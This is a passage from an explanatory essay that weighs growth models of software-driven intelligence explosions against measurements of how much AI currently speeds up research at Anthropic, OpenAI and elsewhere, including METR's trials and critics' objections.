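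With *β* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6, *r* is 1.2, and each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1). With *λ* = 0.4, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes three months, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | 42 months | 30 months | 22 months |
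| Time for a millionfold gain (20 doublings) | 125 months | 60 months | 34 months |

At *r* = 1.2, *A* reaches infinity in the equation after 45 months, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop it first. But the three cases differ little at the start. A thousandfold improvement in software in three and a half years would be a huge change, even though progress at *r* = 0.8 slows throughout. The value of *r* matters most for whether AI could advance far beyond its present level before anyone builds more chips.

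A feedback loop is not unusual by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office photocopier, released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the ones designing Xerox's next photocopier. The gain was so small that the loop died out almost immediately.

They also argue that counting copies understates what better software can do, because developers could run smarter AI researchers instead of more of them. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. If one very capable researcher can similarly outperform many weaker ones, effort grows faster than *A*, and a software explosion can happen even if *r* is somewhat below 1.

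### What the estimates of *r* are worth

On a steady path, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Researchers can estimate it from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of problem-solving software. Drawing on this work, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software performance. They put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even, citing an analysis by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill.

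The data do not support much more confidence than that. The records covered only about ten years for computer vision and about four for reinforcement learning. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill show estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill add that measures of both research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

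Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ enough to change the forecast from a clear slowdown to explosive growth. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power at leading companies have each been growing roughly 3× a year. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, *r* is exactly 1. Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57× would make it 0.4, and Epoch AI's best guess of 10× would make it 2.1.

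### Ideas get harder to find

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The most common objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in almost every area they studied. Between 1930 and the 2010s, the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while the rate of technological improvement stayed about the same. Sustaining Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad uses such findings to argue against the idea that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth.

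The objection shows that Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified. A machine might design a successor twice as able as itself, but that successor might manage an improvement of only 50%, and the next generation one of 25%. The objection does not refute the newer models, which already include such diminishing returns as *β* and compare their size with the extra research effort that better technology makes available.

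Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubled some twenty times over about four decades, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore gave nearly five doublings in the number of components, even though each step was harder than the last. For technology as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' numbers give an *r* of only about 0.3. A self-sustaining explosion is therefore much easier to imagine in software than across all technology, unless research effort keeps growing for some other reason. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, it keeps growing because factories keep making chips to run more AI researchers.

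Software must also reach a limit, and *r* should fall as software approaches it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this limit is far away because language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings. But the estimate compares AI systems with brains, so Yudkowsky's criticism of biological anchors applies to it too.

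### Experiments compete for chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers without adding chips, most of the researchers might lack the computing power to run experiments.

How much this would slow research depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much the other grows. In the following example, thinking and computing power start out equally important, and AI then multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 while computing power stays fixed.

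| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 0.5 | just under 2× |

In the last case, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In the baseline version, which counts all research computing alike, thinking can easily replace computing. In the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, thinking can hardly replace computing at all. The first result would permit a software explosion but the second would not, and data from four companies can't show which assumption is right.

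Both extremes are open to doubt. Researchers learn a lot from small models, but some improvements show their full value only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay fixed, so the largest models might stop growing too. Experiments near that size would then stop needing more compute, and better algorithms would reduce the compute they need. This would ease the bottleneck, though a company would still have to choose which experiments to run on its limited chips.

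MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that when experiments are scarce and AI labour is abundant, it could be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments and analysing every result. Forethought's *Our research* page summarises a similar argument by Daniel Eth and Davidson, who find possible ways round both the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. However, a possible way round is much weaker evidence than a measurement, and no amount of planning can reveal the result of an experiment that depends on facts no one has yet observed.

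AI companies could narrow the uncertainty quite cheaply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power and with both. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and computing power would be a better but more expensive test.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Chips for experiments are one example of a bottleneck. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 how automation could produce explosive growth, but also how a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold growth back. If AI instantly finishes the tasks that take up 90% of a research project's time, and the rest take as long as before, the project takes a tenth as long. Making research ten times faster therefore requires AI to speed up tasks that take up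 at least 90% of the time. If it speeds up only the tasks that take up half the time, research can become at most twice as fast.

The same thing can happen between parts of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast progress in some fields to make up for slow progress in others, but they concede in a footnote that averaging across fields is complicated, because a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. Farming once employed most American workers, but it became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1% of the country's output, and further gains there add little to growth. If AI made mathematics and software nearly free, they too might make up a smaller share of the economy, while the share of slow and expensive work such as drug trials grew.

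World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calls this "endogenous dampening", meaning that the more AI workers there are, the less each further increase adds. But it says explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the research example, if AI cut the share of time taken by slow tasks from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10× to 20× and then 40×. The objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that AI will become very good at the tasks already automated but take over no new ones. It remains serious if nobody can automate the last few tasks, such as waiting twenty years to see whether a treatment is safe.

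In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software can help people design chips, for example, and more output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of research automated in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

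The simulation's result depends mostly on that condition, and the simulation does not show that the condition will hold. Even if it does, growth that is explosive in the mathematical sense may not be fast. According to the article in World Commerce Review, when the feedback is only just strong enough, many decades may pass before it makes much difference to output.

### How strong the loop is now

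The models so far assume that AI has already taken over research. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham, Whitfill and seven other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which also covers the period before that. They ask whether AI progress would speed up by itself if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. It would do so if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

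- the return to research, which is *r*
- how much research effort rises with AI capabilities
- how much capabilities rise with better algorithms

The simpler condition, *r* > 1, is the special case in which the last two numbers multiply to 1. This happens when AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to software efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve 3× a year and that research inputs grow at the same rate, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15%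 more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a labor uplift of 4×, or about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. The 4.5 points from doubling effective compute would then raise research effort by only about half, so the loop would not sustain itself. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff's estimate is likely too high and labor is only one of the inputs to research.

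But the average may hide a recent increase. If capabilities improved at the usual 15 points a year during the seven months in which the staff's estimates rose from 1.25× to 4×, each point raised productivity by about 14%, close to the threshold. The figure would be lower if capabilities improved unusually fast in those months, and the estimates may have risen because the staff became more enthusiastic. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Companies seem to be finding much more use for AI in research than they did a year ago.

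The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve 10× a year, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the return to research is 2.1 and each point needs to add only about 7%, so the average of 9% would already be enough. With Patel and Han's 1.57×, each point would have to add roughly 37%, far above the present average. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how strongly better models affect algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

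AI could also speed up research only briefly. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If this code is 50% efficient now, its efficiency can only double, however good the AI engineers become. The economists think such "growth spurts" are likely because AI is better at some parts of the work than others, and they expect it to help most where a computer can easily check the result.

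For the same reason, AI progress might accelerate in programming, games and mathematics but not in the abilities that most of the economy needs. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread if, for instance, an AI system that excels at optimising algorithms found one that lets models learn new jobs from very few examples.

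### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Some of these disputes are over numbers that companies could measure or already know: how fast the cost of running AI falls, how quickly algorithms improve, and how much a point on the capabilities index adds to research. Better data could narrow the disagreement, at least about the present.

Other disputes are over the form of the equations, which can affect the result more than any of the numbers put into them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation assumes that doubling research effort always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage. In a footnote, they consider a version in which each doubling adds the same fixed amount, as might happen if researchers first do the work they can share out and are left with experiments that have to wait for one another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises yearly progress 13-fold, from 1.5% to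 19.6%, but only by the end of the decade. The decade yields about 70 years' worth of progress instead of more than 300, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this version "the case no longer seems clear".

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord questions another assumption of the standard equations, that improvements feed back at once. In practice, someone has to train and test each new model before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example with *r* = 1.2, the fiftieth doubling would have to take about three days, which is impossible if training a new generation takes at least a month. Growth could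 still be faster than exponential, so Ord's result rules out the most extreme forecasts more clearly than it rules out decades of progress in a few years.

The dispute over the value of the elasticity of substitution is partly of this kind too. Whitfill and Wu got opposite values from the same companies' data under different assumptions about what counts as an experiment. More years of similar data would not settle what counts as an experiment. They also would not show whether the last tasks in research are hard to automate or impossible, because companies automate the easiest tasks first.

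The speed of progress alone is also a poor guide to whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) restates the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 it fades. A company could cross this threshold before anyone noticed progress accelerating, because the early gains would be small. It could also make very rapid progress well below the threshold by buying more chips and hiring more people, as AI companies have done for years.

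## Measurements of how much AI speeds up research now

The growth models need a figure for how much AI helps researchers today. The most direct way to get one is to time people working with and without AI. METR first tried this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

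The slowdown result is now out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the longest time horizon grew twelvefold within a year of 3.7 Sonnet's release. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because several later estimates rely on researchers' own judgments of how much AI helps them.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial now finished 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 newcomers finished 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). These results correspond to labor uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both intervals include zero effect.

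METR does not trust these figures, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and these would have shown the largest gains. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the results are probably a lower bound.

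Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on self-assessment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the first trial, which found a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is a reason to discount their answers.

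METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better-designed pilot in which everyone used AI for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The pilot can't show the total uplift from AI because nobody worked without it. A script's running time is also the kind of clear target that suits AI best. But 1.8x is a big difference between two models released in the same year.

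### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR needed a company's internal records to measure whether AI itself is improving faster, because timing people at their tasks can't show this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

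*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

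The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR estimated that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the released models' scores alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to defend.

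The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 a poor guide to Anthropic. As with Epoch AI's index, what counts as "twice as fast" also depends partly on the choice of scale.

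METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and again stressed its uncertainty. But it thought other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Few people outside Anthropic had expected such a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates both sides of the dispute use, had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In April, Anthropic described the effect of AI as "well short of" a doubling of progress, and by September its published estimate was at least 1.5x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the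 company's early warning threshold.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and faster researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Effective compute then grows 50× a year. For progress to be twice as fast, it has to grow 50 × 50, or 2,500×, a year. Training compute still grows only 5×, so algorithms have to improve 500× instead of 10×. Since 500 is 10^2.7, algorithmic progress has to be 2.7 times as fast. If algorithms normally improve only 3× a year,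 algorithmic progress has to be about 3.5 times as fast.

Better algorithms require experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips for experiments stays on trend, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Cotra allows for a 2x to 3x speedup in algorithmic progress, which requires a labor uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months at that pace.

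Greenblatt gives labor slightly more weight. In his model, software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Combining this with the rates of growth above gives the following speeds, before ideas become harder to find:

| Labor uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
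| 7x | 2.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.2x to 2.7x |

The last column starts from algorithmic gains of 3× a year at the low end and 10× at the high end. In the bottom row, researchers work twelve times as fast, but AI improves less than three times as fast.

For this calculation, Greenblatt defines a 4x uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* as being as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some work. By this definition, he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4x in the spring, when its staff reported that figure.

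METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the uplift from AI without relying on people's opinions of their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, his simplest model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8x. If AI speeds up critical code less than routine code, the estimate falls to 2.3–2.7x.

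But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. In the first METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, perhaps partly because the code was wordier. Kwa also gives examples from METR of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. He settled on an estimate of about 2.5x, which by the table would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is far short of a doubling, but the estimate is for the spring, before several newer models came out.

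### How the result became a forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put AI's part of the acceleration at 1.7x, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). They calculate that this puts reality five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's.

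They then produced new dates for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the staff's own estimates of labor uplift | mid-2028 |
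| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

"Research taste" here means skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The first method assumes that progress continues at its new rate without accelerating further. It still gives a date in 2027, so the forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion having begun.

The last method does allow for further acceleration. The model runs many simulations with different settings, and Lifland and colleagues kept those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the median run they kept, a superhuman AI researcher arrives only three months later. When they also required progress to be only 1.2 times as fast in May, the forecast moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

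Keeping only the matching runs is reasonable if the settings were wrong but the equations are right. But an outcome that had less than a 4% chance is also a reason to suspect the equations, and if they are wrong, the matching runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the model's settings and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. Their surprise may also have been justified, because if METR's guess is too high and AI accounts for a speed-up of only 1.2x or 1.3x, their old model needs much less correction.

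The median surviving run also assumes that by September AI had the research taste of a median human researcher. In Epoch AI's tests in the autumn, models preferred their own work to better human work, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The methods all use recent measurements of the same few models, and several depend on Anthropic's own figures, so they are not independent checks on each other.

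### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli made the most detailed criticism in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but within about two weeks he changed his mind about what they imply.

One of his objections concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks has almost certainly grown faster than usual. When AI makes researchers more productive, each can make good use of more chips, so a sensible company would supply more. Greenblatt's model predicts that if Anthropic gave experiments twice as much computing power as the trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI.

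In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that accounting for growth in R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's model, if labor and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of their combined effect. Applying that to METR's 80% gives a rough estimate of 44%. Tadepalli adds that the conclusion does not depend on this formula.

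Tadepalli inferred the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than from its accounts. METR's staff saw internal data on computing and still guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, but their reasons are redacted. It also isn't clear that the extra chips are a rival explanation. In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic bought them or moved them to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, so AI would be an indirect cause of that part of the acceleration too.

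The objection matters more for the future than for the past. A software intelligence explosion is supposed to need no additional chips. If almost half of today's acceleration requires them, Anthropic can sustain that pace only while it keeps buying chips faster or taking them from other uses. Tadepalli concludes that governments could slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use for research.

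### Twelve times as fast, or 1.3 times

Anthropic's staff have used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to report how much the latest model speeds up their work. By October the reported speedup had reached 12x. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra notes that the figure fits surprisingly well with the 10x she had derived from METR's estimate of overall progress.

Tadepalli finds even 7x implausible, although he had used it in his own explainer. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 7x makes software progress 2.9 times as fast, and losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would slow it by the same factor. A 7x uplift would therefore imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 90% of its computing power for experiments, or dismissing 98% of its researchers, to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

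OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a survey of the company's own staff. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, losing 30% of the computing power slows software progress by about 15%. A labor uplift of 1.3x is enough to make up for that, but would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

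The two surveys involved different comparisons, however. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful to programmers, while a claim of being 12 times as fast implies a comparison with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already gave an uplift of 2x, the newest AI's 1.3x improvement on it would make the total uplift 2.6x. This does not fully justify the higher figure. METR measured acceleration since October 2025, so a large part of what needs explaining is the improvement over the models of that time, and 1.3x is too small to explain much of it.

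METR's experiment also compared a newer model with an older one, using a fixed task. The improvement was 1.8x, which is between the figures from the two surveys. The speedup reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, which would be a threefold gain in seven months. An improvement of 1.8x from one model to the next makes that gain more plausible, but research also involves many tasks less suited to AI than speeding up a script.

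The wording of a question can also change the answers. Tadepalli suspects that people who report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to report being 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same. His own review of METR's findings took eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold gain on one piece of work. He warns that someone who remembers a recent success like this may report it as their average across all work. Asking people to trade AI against colleagues or chips is better because it makes them consider what they would lose.

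### Evidence from Anthropic's rivals

If AI were already speeding up research decisively, the company with the best internal models should be increasing its lead over the others. Tadepalli had expected this to happen and no longer considered Google DeepMind a serious competitor, but its new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. He also thinks DeepMind's own measurements of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic, which suggests that a company can still build leading models without an extraordinary boost from AI.

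Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, makes a related argument from OpenAI's data in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI coding tools by about 900% since July and were changing about eight times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too.

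Both observations are only indirect evidence against the higher estimates. A count of experiments misses any improvement in how well researchers choose them, and it can stay flat while each experiment becomes larger. It could also be flat because chips had become the bottleneck. DeepMind could have made up ground by adopting methods that others had already shown to work. Public models also may not show the real gap between companies. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that companies keep stronger models for internal use and run them with far more computing power than the public gets. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models, but regards the smaller public gap as evidence against one company gaining a lead that others can't close.

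### From faster research to superintelligence

Tadepalli argues that even if METR is right about both the speed and the cause, its findings concern only the automation of AI research. The next step is to go from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats the top experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more research problem, but people who expect it to take long usually disagree. They think AI also needs data from fields outside AI research, where results come slowly and nobody can score them automatically. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

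The objection holds against anyone who treats METR's estimate as direct evidence of superintelligence in 2027. It is weaker against the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who all expect a superhuman AI researcher that year but give only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Faster AI research should also lead to earlier attempts to learn from slow and poorly measured work, but those attempts may fail, so the findings are weak evidence of how quickly medicine or physics will advance.

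### Are discoveries coming faster?

Faster research should eventually increase the rate of discovery. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such an increase in public records for METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, and checked whether the rate had changed around January 2026.

The clearest change by far was in the number of software security flaws disclosed. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Microsoft was on course to report about 2.5 times as many flaws as in the previous year, although only 1.3% of its reports mentioned AI.

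Many of the additional flaws were minor, and the number of discoveries can rise much faster than their importance. Across all software, 45% more flaws were disclosed in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the increase in exploited flaws may still catch up.

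Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics has probably sped up, but they found no good way to measure the acceleration. Monthly postings of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this may reflect easier writing as much as more discovery. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. Solutions to these problems are better evidence than a count of papers because nobody chose the problems to suit AI, but the lists are short and solutions are rare.

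The results for algorithms fit least well with the claim that AI is already transforming AI research. Cunningham and Rush examined seven long-running records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, participants had credited AI with five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year from better software, as it had since 2013. Cunningham and Rush call the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many individual successes AI companies have announced.

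They suggest several explanations. People may have spent much more money using AI to find security flaws than using it to improve Stockfish. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, or the data on algorithms may be too sparse to show a change. Companies also have a strong reason to keep improvements to their training methods secret, so the field that matters most for AI progress is one of the hardest to observe from outside. The public contests may not show what AI could do in this field, because Anthropic has deliberately limited how much Fable 5 helps outside users develop frontier language models.

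## Past technological revolutions and the spread of AI through the economy

An AI company can use a better model the day it finishes training it, but a hospital has to wait for somebody to build a product around the model, and then test it, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. The last step in the argument, from capable AI to a transformed world, depends on how long this process takes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that it takes decades, and would do so even if AI learned to improve itself. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

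### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divided the path from laboratory to economy into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much it helps users | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
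| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Time horizons and capability indexes measure only the first stage. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

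People can be slow to adopt a product even when it works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the model automatically. Part of the delay came from making users choose a model from a menu, which a company can fix quickly. Institutions are harder to change. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernising is obvious.

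Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. The essay *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop. Waymo had to learn from slow, careful trials on real roads, where errors can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable uses of AI to be more like driving than chess.

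They give little attention to self-improving AI because the limits they describe lie outside the AI system, and the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't refute them, but it makes that exception more relevant than it was in 2025.

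### Why the electric motor took forty years

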